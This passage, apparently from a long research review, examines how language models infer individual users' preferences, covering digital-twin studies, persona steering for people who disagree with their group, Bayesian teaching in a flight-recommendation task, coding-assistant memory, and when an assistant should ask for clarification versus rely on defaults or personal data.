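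The model could also overstate the differences between groups. In a study of hidden fees, liberals supported regulation more than conservatives did, and the same was true of their twins, but the liberals' twins supported it more strongly than the liberals themselves. Twins' answers can therefore vary too little overall and still exaggerate how much a person's politics affect their views.

### Results with newer models

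GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained further on the participants' earlier data. None achieved a higher correlation than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, set to zero. With that setting, ordinary GPT-4.1 reached a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

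In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested models including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B on 17 tasks from the survey that the Columbia participants had taken. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than chance could explain.

They also found that the relevance of the information mattered more than the amount. When they predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire, using only the traits and answers most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as using everything on record. This suggests that an assistant could learn more about what a traveller wants from a few past bookings than from hundreds of answers about other parts of the traveller's life.

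Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. But a stronger model can't recover information that the record doesn't contain, and the statistical model's low scores suggest that missing information is part of the problem.

### Interviews and relative accuracy

An earlier study seems to tell a different story. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed each of just over a thousand Americans for two hours and used the transcripts to build twins. As Peng and colleagues recount, these twins had a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy allows for the fact that people don't always give the same answer twice:

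relative accuracy = (twin's accuracy) / (person's accuracy in repeating their own answers)

If people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later and the twins get 68% right, dividing 68 by 80 gives a relative accuracy of 85%. The adjustment is fair because nobody can be expected to predict answers that change for no particular reason. But it still rewards twins for giving common answers. The Columbia participants' twins had a relative accuracy of 88% in an earlier test, yet in the new studies they did little better than twins built from demographics alone.

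The gain over demographics is therefore more informative than the 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives figures from a 2026 version of the interview study. On the same survey, relative accuracy was 0.74 with demographics only, 0.83 with the interview, and 0.86 with both the interview and survey answers. The interview added 9 percentage points, far more than the full record added in the Columbia studies.

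One possible explanation is that people reveal more about themselves in a long conversation than by ticking boxes. Another is that the interviews covered some of the same subjects as the survey. Peng and colleagues note that the interview data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how closely the interviews matched the test questions. Their own studies deliberately included new tasks and materials. The interview twins were also less accurate in economic games, with a relative accuracy of 0.66.

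### Correlation across questions

Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation than the Columbia team, but they calculated it differently. For each person, they measured whether the questions that got higher numbers from that person also got higher numbers from their twin. A model can do well on this measure without knowing anything about the person, because some questions get higher answers from almost everybody.

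The flight ratings from the discussion of distinctive accuracy show how this happens. A default-only model predicts the average traveller's ratings for everyone: 4.5 out of 5 for a low fare, 4 for few stops and 2.5 for legroom. For a traveller who gives 5, 4 and 2, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across the three questions is 0.996. For the status collector, who gives 4.5, 1 and 2.5, it is still 0.32, even though the model is badly wrong about few stops, the one rating that makes her unusual. On any one question, the model predicts the same rating for both travellers, so its predictions can't correlate with their answers across people.

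A correlation across questions mixes knowledge of the person with knowledge of people in general. Subtracting each question's average answer first, as the measure of distinctive accuracy does, would solve this problem.

Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for the same models. In the tasks from the Columbia participants' survey, the correlations across questions were medium to large, but most correlations across people were small. They found the same pattern in their personality tests, whatever information they gave the model.

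The correlation across questions is still useful to someone building an assistant, because an assistant often has to decide which of several things matters most to a single user. But the correlation can't show whether the assistant got the order right by knowing that user or by knowing what most users care about.

### When more personal information helps

Kinzinger and Hartmann tested how predictions improve as a model receives more information about a person. They used answers that 500 people gave to a large German household survey in 2023. They held back 183 questions for testing and gave three open models (Qwen3-30B, Gemma 4 26B and Ministral 3 14B) up to 766 of each person's other answers, starting with 38 demographic ones and adding the rest in four equal batches.

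Giving the models the full record instead of demographics raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and the correlation across people by about 0.22. Gemma had the best accuracy, 78.8%. Qwen had the best correlation, 0.590, which is about three times the main result in the Columbia studies. Most of the improvement came from the second and third batches of answers. Starting with the questions on which people differed most, rather than using a random order, made no clear difference.

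They then sorted the test questions into three groups by how well one version of Qwen had done with no personal information. When the model had the full record instead of demographics, its accuracy was 8.6 points higher on the hardest questions, 6.1 on the middle group and 2.2 on the easiest. This fits the idea that a good default hides the value of personal information, because knowing more about a person can't help much if nearly everyone gives the answer the model would have guessed anyway.

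The contrast is partly because the easiest questions had less room for improvement. Accuracy on them rose from 88.4% to 90.6%, which cut the remaining error by nearly a fifth. The hardest questions started with far more error, and their proportional improvement may have been similar. The results are also grouped by question, not by person. A question can be hard because people's answers vary widely or because the model's default is a bad guess about Germans in general, and personal information would help in both cases. Testing whether that information helps atypical people most would require sorting the people on each question by how far they were from the average.

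The high correlation also depends on the subject matter. Only 3.8% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about subjects like work, income, housing and migration, where one fact about a person often narrows down another. Knowing someone's job, for example, helps much more in predicting their income than in predicting what they would enjoy. The test questions were also chosen at random from the same survey as the answers the models received, while the Columbia participants took part in entirely new studies.

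On average, Qwen's answers varied 99% as much as people's, Ministral's 107% and Gemma's 88%. Kinzinger and Hartmann count a ratio close to 100% as a success, which it is for a simulated survey. But even with a correlation of 0.590 between guesses and real answers, guesses about individuals should vary only 59% as much as people's answers do. A twin that varies as much as a real population may be treating weak clues about a person as strong ones.

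All three models were more accurate with the original questions and answers than with a written summary, at least when they had the full record. This may be partly because summaries blur details. For example, one woman had chosen the lowest of six points for how annoyed she gets when others take attention away from her, but the summary included only that she doesn't react annoyed. Having the models reason before answering improved the correlation for Qwen and Gemma but hardly changed accuracy.

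### People who disagree with their group

Average scores on survey questions can't show what a model does when a person's view conflicts with the usual view of their group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tests this directly. It defines an incongruous persona as one in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. In Pew Research Center survey data, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

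Liu and colleagues chose 60 opinions on politics, race and gender from Pew's surveys. They asked seven models to write statements from the point of view of someone with a given opinion. Some prompts also named a group the person belonged to, for which the opinion was either typical or untypical. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the opinion or its opposite. The table gives the average share of statements that supported the given opinion.

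| Subject | Opinion only | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion untypical of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Across the three subjects, the models scored 9.7 percentage points lower when the opinion was untypical of the group than when it was typical. The first column makes this result convincing, because adding a group that usually holds the opinion made almost no difference, while adding a group that usually rejects it lowered the score by 15.7 points in politics. In PersonaMem-v2, models had to find a user's unusual taste in a long history, so they could have missed it. Here the prompt stated the opinion, and the group label still made some statements more stereotypical.

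The instructions may explain part of the gap. The models had to write something the persona would agree with and others would disagree with. A liberal who wants higher military spending shares that opinion with many conservatives, so a model might reasonably write about something else that sets the person apart.

The models tested, from the Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5 families, are also very old. Even so, GPT-3.5 scored about the same on gender for typical opinions (98.0%) and untypical ones (98.6%), though on politics it dropped from 100% for typical opinions to 83.5% for untypical ones. These results don't establish that current models fail as often when a user plainly states an unusual opinion.

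Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to correct the problem with a method they call QuirkyMind. It also uses Pew survey data, and works in three steps:

1. A separate program compresses a short description of the person and the current question into a list of numbers. A small network turns these into 32 artificial "words" that go into the language model along with the ordinary text.
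2. The model works through a series of questions that the person has already answered. One part of the training moves the model's internal summary closer to the person's real answer and away from the other options. Another part adjusts the artificial words so that the model produces that answer.
3. A small set of extra weights adapts the model to the final task, while its original weights stay fixed.

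The next table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions with an ordinary prompt and with the full method. An answer counts as incongruous if it isn't the most common one in the person's group.

| Model | Congruous: before → after | Incongruous: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% → 35.4% | 28.4% → 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3% → 39.8% | 27.8% → 36.5% |
| Mistral 8B | 28.5% → 40.6% | 26.8% → 38.2% |

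The method improved the models' accuracy in predicting incongruous survey answers, where people disagree with their group, by 5.5 to 11.4 percentage points. But it improved accuracy on congruous answers even more in all three models, so the gap between the two grew.

Some of the gain may not come from knowledge of the person. The full method uses earlier answers that the ordinary prompt leaves out, and it trains on other people's answers to the survey, which could teach the model which options are popular. The politics results support this possibility. With an ordinary prompt, all three models scored exactly 12.3% on incongruous answers, as they would if they all chose the same option every time. A model could improve on that score just by learning a better default answer.

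The results for Llama are also inconsistent. Chu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 40.7% after training, which is higher than its accuracy on either congruous or incongruous answers. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Their definition of incongruity is also very broad. About 61% of the cases in their data count as incongruous, because a group's most common answer is often not the answer of a majority. Someone who gives the second most common answer also counts as incongruous, but is hardly an atypical user. The gains in the table could come mostly from such people, and the method might do little for someone whose view is rare in their group.

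## Learning from what a requester has chosen before

A traveller's past bookings are more direct evidence of which flight she wants than her survey answers are. In a simple enough setting, researchers can calculate exactly how much each booking reveals about her preferences, then compare a language model's guesses with the best guesses possible from that evidence. They couldn't do this with the hints in PersonaMem-v2 or the records behind digital twins.

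### The flight-recommendation task

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted the flight-booking task of Lin and colleagues so that the assistant has to learn from choices alone. A simple program plays the traveller and a language model plays the booking assistant. They go through five rounds of the same three steps:

1. The assistant sees three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price.
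2. It recommends one of them.
3. The traveller tells it whether that was the right flight and, if not, which one was.

Each traveller has a hidden weight for each of the four features: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means the traveller prefers low values, such as an early departure or a low price, and a weight of 0 means the traveller doesn't care. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the traveller picks the flight with the highest score:

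score = sum over the four features of (weight × value)

Five possible weights for each of four features make 625 combinations. The test leaves out the simulated traveller who cares about none of the features and uses the other 624 equally often, so someone who wants long, expensive flights is as common as someone who wants short, cheap ones. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, knowing what most real travellers want is little help, and there is no hint of a group the traveller might belong to.

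Qiu and colleagues compare the language models with a Bayesian assistant, an ordinary program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It first gives all 624 travellers the same probability. After each choice, it rules out everyone who would have chosen differently and shares the probability equally among the rest. It then averages the remaining travellers' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest with those averages.

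### One update by hand

A smaller version of the task has only two features, stops and price, and only three possible weights, −1, 0 and +1. That leaves eight possible travellers, each with a starting probability of 1/8. The first round offers three flights:

- Flight A has no stops (0) and is expensive (0.9).
- Flight B has one stop (0.5) and a middling price (0.5).
- Flight C has two stops (1) and is cheap (0.2).

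| Weight on stops | Weight on price | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.2 | A |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | A |
| −1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | A |
| 0 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 | C |
| 0 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| +1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | C |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | C |
| +1 | +1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | C |

Suppose the traveller chooses C. The probability of each of the four who would have chosen A falls to 0, and the probability of each of the other four rises to 1/4. The remaining four have average weights of +0.75 for stops and −0.25 for price. If the next round offers a cheap non-stop flight (price 0.2) and an expensive flight with two stops (price 0.9), these averages give scores of −0.05 and 0.525, so the assistant recommends the expensive flight.

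That would be a strange offer for most real people, since someone who took a cheap flight with two stops was probably saving money. The assistant makes it because its prior assigns a high probability to people who like stops. Suppose instead the bargain hunter, who cares only about price, is 12 times as common as each of the three travellers who like stops. After the first choice, the bargain hunter has a probability of 12/15, or 80%. The average weights become +0.2 and −0.8, and the assistant recommends the cheap non-stop flight.

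If the traveller turns that option down for the expensive flight with two stops, both versions of the assistant rule out that the traveller is a bargain hunter. One choice is enough because the simulated travellers never make mistakes. An assistant for real people, who sometimes make mistakes, would need more evidence before giving up its default.

### How models and people did

In the next table, the accuracy scores for the language models and the Bayesian assistant are for 100 new sets of flights, after seeing one choice and after seeing five. Guessing at random gets 33%. The human assistants were 720 online participants, who worked with 48 of the simulated travellers. Their scores are for the flights they saw during the five rounds, not new ones, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

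| Assistant | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Five of the eight models gained three points or less from four more choices, while the Bayesian assistant gained 23. A model whose only fault was giving personal evidence too little weight should still improve as the evidence builds up, as in the shrinkage formula. Gemma 2 9B didn't improve even after 30 rounds, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help. Llama 3.3 70B, however, gained 13 points, more than people did.

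A model can score low even if it has learned something about the traveller. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences, its accuracy was still only 38%, so it was bad at applying preferences as well as at inferring them. They also asked models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then used a program to find the best flight for those ratings. This raised Gemma's accuracy to 48% and Gemini's to 57%, which is still far below what the traveller's choices made possible. The models had learned more than their recommendations showed, much as the models that Feng and colleagues tested could recall preferences they didn't act on.

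Qiu and colleagues also asked two models what they assumed before seeing any choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards cheap, short and early flights, which is probably what most travellers want. Gemma 2 9B mostly answered "no preference", apart from a moderate preference for fewer stops. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work, that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemini's answers fit this better than Gemma's, though a model's stated assumptions may not be the ones it uses.

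People relied on the same rule. One simulated traveller cared mostly about leaving early and not at all about price. In one round, 60% of the human assistants recommended the cheapest flight to this traveller, who wanted the one at 6 a.m.

A model that barely adjusts its default assumptions should do worst with travellers who are far from those defaults, and Gemma did. Its final accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a traveller's weights and Gemma's defaults, and the most unusual travellers were about two units away.

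### The same models with real travellers

Qiu and colleagues then had 500 people choose flights for themselves. Each person rated their own preferences and picked one of three flights in each of five rounds. The untrained models did well with these people almost from the start, but they still didn't improve between rounds.

The likely reason is that most of the participants wanted similar things, especially low prices. To check, Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated travellers whose preferences matched ones that the participants had stated. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to around 60%. The model and the task were the same, and the model had no more information about any individual than before, so a good default can easily be mistaken for an understanding of individuals.

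Real people were also harder to predict than simulated ones. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some may have been inattentive, and some may have had preferences that four ratings don't capture.

### Learning from an ideal assistant's guesses

The models' poor updating was fixable. Qiu and colleagues trained the three smallest models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated traveller, in two ways. In oracle teaching, the model learns to imitate an assistant that knows the traveller's preferences and always recommends the right flight. In Bayesian teaching, it learns to imitate the Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five choices.

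| Model | No extra training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model can learn more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, including wrong ones, than from the right answers. In the first round, the right answer depends on weights that the assistant cannot know, so a model cannot learn to produce it from the conversation. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on what the traveller has revealed so far, so a model that imitates it can learn how a guess should follow from the evidence, even when there is little evidence.

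Random mistakes don't have the same effect. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45% accuracy. The Bayesian assistant didn't need the right prior, since Gemma still reached 66% when it imitated one that started from the opposite of Gemma's own assumptions. The training also made Gemma sensitive to how informative a choice is. For example, a choice between two flights that differ only in price is strong evidence about the person's price preference. The trained model's accuracy rose with more informative choices, up to a point, while the original model's didn't.

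The skill carried over to tasks that weren't in the training. Bayesian teaching with flights raised Gemma's score on hotel recommendations from 37% to 66%. On a harder shopping task with real products, in which users wanted things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL, Gemma rose from 54% to 73% and Qwen from 43% to 69%. Models trained directly on the shopping task scored higher, at 81% to 84%.

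Like the gains from training on PersonaMem-v2, these gains suggest that models are poor at inferring what individuals want largely because of how developers train them. The evidence here is stronger in one respect, because the simulated travellers belong to no group and the models therefore can't have improved by getting better at stereotyping.

After training, Gemma's accuracy no longer fell for travellers whose preferences were far from its starting assumptions. However, Qiu and colleagues measured distance from each model's own assumptions, which training may have changed. Gemma may have learned to move away from its default assumptions, or those assumptions may just have become weaker.

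When Qiu and colleagues scored the models on preferences that real participants had stated, the original Gemma did best before any choices were available, but the Bayesian-taught Gemma overtook it as choices accumulated. Training on a population in which every preference is equally common seems to have taught Gemma to learn from individuals but made it lose some useful knowledge of people in general. With real people, the trained models also did better than the Bayesian assistant, probably because they tolerated inconsistent choices that it treated as proof of a person's preferences.

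The models in these experiments are old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether newer models need the training tested in the experiments or would benefit from it.

### Whether the trained models use their beliefs

A model could imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without keeping anything like the assistant's running estimate of the traveller's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such estimates inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, focusing on Gemma.

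The first measure, "Bayes accuracy", was how often each model recommended the same flight as the Bayesian assistant, whether or not the traveller wanted that flight. It was 0.84 after Bayesian teaching and 0.69 after oracle teaching. The Bayesian-taught model also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Bayesian assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice.

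Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the Bayesian assistant's current beliefs from the models' hidden states. For each feature, a probe predicted the probability of each of the five possible weights. They scored the probes by their divergence from the assistant's beliefs, where 0 is a perfect match. The beliefs became readable from around layers 15 to 25 of 42. At the best layers, the divergence for the beliefs held before the last choice was 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching. A probe that gave all five weights the same probability would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes of the original Gemma did about as badly.

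To test whether the models acted on these beliefs, the researchers edited the beliefs. They took the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian assistant was most convinced that the traveller liked, say, long flights, and averaged the model's hidden states. They then blended this average into the model's hidden states during other conversations. An edit succeeded if the model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have changed with the same altered belief, or stayed the same when the Bayesian assistant's would have stayed the same. The score is the average of the success rates in these two cases, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get 0.5.

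The Bayesian-taught Gemma scored 0.77, and random edits of the same size had almost no effect. This comes close to the test proposed above for the two frequent flyers from Dallas. The belief is about one traveller's preference, editing it changes the booking, and the score falls if the edit also changes bookings that should stay the same.

But the evidence that beliefs cause the recommendations is partial. Editing a single token in a single layer had no effect, and editing only four tokens changed few recommendations, so the belief seems to be spread over many places in the model. The belief could still be read from later layers, but editing it there had no effect. Editing also had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, even though Bayesian teaching had improved both models' recommendations.

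The oracle-taught Gemma scored only 0.52, which suggests that it hardly used its beliefs. But Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayesian-taught model, so the comparison may be unfair to the oracle-taught one.

A separate calculation supports the same conclusion without any editing. Tsvilodub and colleagues read the beliefs out of each model and used the Bayesian assistant's rule to pick the flight. For the Bayesian-taught Gemma, this raised Bayes accuracy only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already making nearly full use of the beliefs the probes could find. For the oracle-taught Gemma, accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so the model contained information about the traveller that its recommendations did not fully use.

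### Habits that recur across coding sessions

The flight task uses choices among fixed options. In ordinary work, an assistant is more likely to learn from earlier requests that needed clarification. A programmer who asks to "normalize" a column of numbers might want to rescale it to run from 0 to 1, or to express each value as the number of standard deviations from the average. If she has always meant the second, an assistant with access to her earlier sessions shouldn't have to ask again.

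In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CAPA to test this. They had a language model rewrite short Python exercises with clear instructions as vague requests from simulated users. Each user has two of six habits, such as leaving out context or using a technical word in a personal sense, and keeps them from session to session. The benchmark contains 60 combinations of user profile and habits, each with five finished sessions as history and five new ones as the test. The assistant can ask questions or submit code for up to eight turns, and hidden tests largely determine whether the code does what the user wanted.

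Twelve models took the test with and without the user's history. On average, the history raised the share of tasks they solved in their first reply by 15.6 percentage points, and the share they solved within eight turns by 6.8. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most on first replies, from 24.3% to 60.3%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 15.3% to 17.7%. With the original, clear instructions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 90% of tasks in their first reply, so the vagueness of the test's instructions caused most of the failures.

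A user's history could help by showing that user's habits or by showing what users in the benchmark are generally like. To separate these explanations, Xu and colleagues repeated the test on three models using sessions from other users. The table gives the share of tasks solved in the first reply.

| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
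| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

Almost all of GPT-5.5's improvement came from having any history at all. Replacing strangers' sessions with the user's own added only two percentage points, or 6 of the 300 test sessions, which could easily be chance. Strangers' sessions may have taught GPT-5.5 what people in this benchmark usually mean, or just encouraged it to write code immediately instead of asking a question. For GLM-5.2, the same replacement added 12 points, or 36 sessions, so that model seems to have learned something about the particular user.

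The comparison may understate the value of personal history. Each user has two of only six habits, so about 60% of other users share at least one habit with any given user, and strangers' sessions could contain some of the same information as the user's own. CAPA also doesn't separate users who mean the usual thing from users who mean something rare, so its scores can't show whether history helps atypical users most.

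How the assistant receives the history matters too. Xu and colleagues tried two memory systems, mem0 and A-mem, which store and retrieve notes about past sessions instead of showing the model the sessions themselves. With mem0, GLM-5.2 solved 18.7% of tasks in its first reply, the same as with no history. These systems store facts, so they may miss a habit of leaving something out. A method designed for the purpose did better. It used a second model to look through the history for a consistent habit and either point to the most useful session or advise the assistant on what it still needed to ask. This raised GPT-5.5 from 31.0% to 44.3% and GLM-5.2 from 46.7% to 51.3%.

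### How people adapt to a partner

People in the flight task improved by only 8 points over five rounds, but people learn quickly how a partner uses words. *From partners to populations* describes an experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark in which a speaker repeatedly described the same abstract figures to a listener. In games of this kind, a first description might be "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". After three to six repetitions, "martini" is often enough, though an eavesdropper who missed the earlier rounds often can't tell what it means.

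After six rounds, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener with someone new. The speakers went back to long descriptions of the figures, then shortened them again with the new listener. They had separated what they learned about one listener from what they could expect of anyone. Listeners picked the wrong figure only about 2% of the time, so the speakers judged well how much each listener would understand.

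*From partners to populations* explains this with the same two-level structure as the partial-pooling listener. In another study it cites, groups of eight people played a drawing game in pairs. They started afresh with each of their first few partners, but with later partners their first drawings were closer to the ones they had already settled on. There were only four such groups.

Partners in these games are easier to learn about than the simulated travellers. They cooperate, they can show that they haven't understood, and both sides adjust. A traveller in the flight task only picks flights, and each pick depends on four weights at once. So the games don't show that people are better than language models at inferring what someone wants from their choices.

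Knowing someone for years doesn't guarantee better guesses either. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness makes people overestimate how well they communicate. In one experiment, participants followed directions from either a friend or a stranger, and some objects were visible only to the participant. Those listening to a friend were more likely to look at and reach for an object that the friend couldn't see, and so couldn't have meant.

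They also tested 24 married couples. According to UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds*, two couples at a time sat with their backs to each other and tried to work out what the others meant by ambiguous everyday phrases. People overestimated how well they had conveyed their meaning, more so with their spouse than with strangers. *Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021), a later study of the same bias, summarises the earlier result as showing that spouses and strangers understood the speaker equally well.

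With only 24 couples, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for spouses. Couples at home also share a situation that helps them understand each other, which is mostly missing when they hear ambiguous phrases in a laboratory. The overconfidence is harder to dismiss because it also appeared between friends.

Savitsky and colleagues suggest that people track a stranger's different point of view because they know they have to, but relax with a friend and rely more on their own. When the words are ambiguous, a listener close to the speaker may therefore still fall back on a default, based on what the listener would have meant by those words instead of what most people would.

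## When to keep the default, when to use personal information and when to ask

An assistant given an underspecified request can act on the default reading, act on what it knows about the requester, or ask a question first. Even if it knows the requester well, it can still guess wrong.

### The ask-or-guess rule

The assistant should ask when

(chance of a wrong guess) × (cost of a wrong guess) > (cost of asking)

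Suppose a wrong, non-refundable ticket to Denver costs the traveller $200, and answering a question costs her the equivalent of $5 in time and annoyance. The assistant should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/200, or 2.5%. If one traveller in ten wants extra stops, booking the direct flight without asking has an expected cost of $20, so the assistant should ask everybody. If travellers could change the ticket for $30, the expected cost would be $3, and the assistant should book the direct flight without asking.

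*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version, which also covers questions that only partly settle the matter:

net value of a question = (expected value of acting after the answer) − (value of acting now) − (cost of asking)

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar idea, expected regret, to study when people ask.

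*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question is useless if the answer wouldn't change anything. The user also has to be able to answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives two examples from software work. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer gives little guidance. A question about the internal state of the cache manager might be very useful, but a typical user couldn't answer it.

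The assistant also has to think of the right question. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) samples several possible questions and actions, then checks whether the best question, minus a penalty for asking it, is worth more than the best action. If every sampled question assumes a direct flight, such as whether the traveller wants to leave before noon, none of them will reveal that she is a status collector.

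### How the rule fails an atypical user

Now suppose only one traveller in a hundred wants extra stops. Guessing costs $2 on average, less than the $5 for asking, so the assistant books the direct flight. Asking all hundred travellers would cost $500 and save $200, so the assistant is right, on average, not to ask. But the one traveller who wants extra stops to collect status loses $200, which a $5 question would have prevented.

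The assistant is 99% confident, which is accurate for travellers in general. But that confidence comes entirely from the population, so the assistant would be just as confident about anyone who typed the same sentence, including the one person in a hundred it is wrong about.

The problem is worse if the prior is also mistaken. If the assistant estimates that 1% of its users want extra stops when 10% do, it calculates an expected cost of $2 when the real figure is $20. A model that gives the rare reading zero probability will always calculate that asking has no value, however expensive the mistake.

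A small amount of personal evidence can be enough to justify a question. If the rare reading has a 1% probability, switching to it would take evidence that favors it by more than 99 to 1. Raising its probability to 2.5%, which is enough to justify asking, takes evidence of only about 2.5 to 1. The earlier two-stop booking favors the rare reading by 4 to 1, so it justifies asking but is far too weak to change the flight.

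Asking is also more worthwhile if the assistant remembers the answer. If the traveller will make ten bookings and wouldn't correct the assistant's mistakes, guessing has an expected cost of $20 over the ten. Asking once still costs $5, so the assistant should ask every new user. In the CAPA coding test, assistants similarly solved more tasks without asking a question when they could use earlier sessions.

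### When personal information makes answers worse

More information about the person asking should make a wrong guess less likely, but models often use it badly. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on ten sets of problems, ranging from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. Simulated users posed each problem and had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon it should contain.

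The models answered each problem in three conditions. They saw only the problem, or had up to five turns in which to ask the user about preferences, or received the full list of preferences. Li and colleagues then calculated how much of the possible improvement the models achieved by asking:

score = 100 × (after asking − generic) / (full list − generic)

If a generic answer gets 3 out of 5 for fitting the user's preferences, an answer after asking gets 2.8, and one based on the full list gets 4, the score is −20. Scores were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%). Each combination averages over many users, so the share of individual answers that got worse may differ. The highest score was 40.3, so even the best combination achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

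The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models then changed parts of the answer that were already fine. Models that asked more questions tended to give answers that fit users' preferences better. But when the experimenters set the number of questions, a higher number made answers fit worse in mathematics and science and better in social tasks. So asking too few questions can't be the whole explanation.

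Personalising also lowered accuracy, from 65.2% for generic answers to 61.8% when the models had the full list of preferences and 60.1% after they asked about them. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test covers how users want something explained, not what they want done.

A personalised answer can also leave out things the person would have wanted. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models 100 requests for advice from each of 50 imaginary people. They pooled all the options the models suggested, about 20 per request, and marked which would be useful to each person. Then they measured what share of those useful options each model recommended.

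GPT-5.4 recommended 87.4% of the useful options when it had no personal information, 66.4% when it had records of earlier conversations, and 34.2% when it had a profile of the person. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the same order, were 86.2%, 46.4% and 40.1%. All 13 models recommended fewer useful options when they had a profile.

The models omitted different useful options depending on the person's gender, age, physical health and other attributes, and Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies stereotypes. The measure counts only omitted options that were annotated as useful to that person, so it doesn't penalise a model for reasonably leaving out hiking for someone with a bad knee. The models were therefore applying assumptions about a group to people those assumptions didn't fit.

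The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A short, well-chosen list scores badly on this measure even if it is exactly what the person wanted. A regression in the same paper, on 200 pairs of people and requests, estimates that a profile lowers the score by only 0.055. If the score runs from 0 to 1, that is 5.5 percentage points, much less than the drops above. Telling models to consider first whether they needed the personal information helped only a little. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% without personal information.

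### Which users gain from a profile

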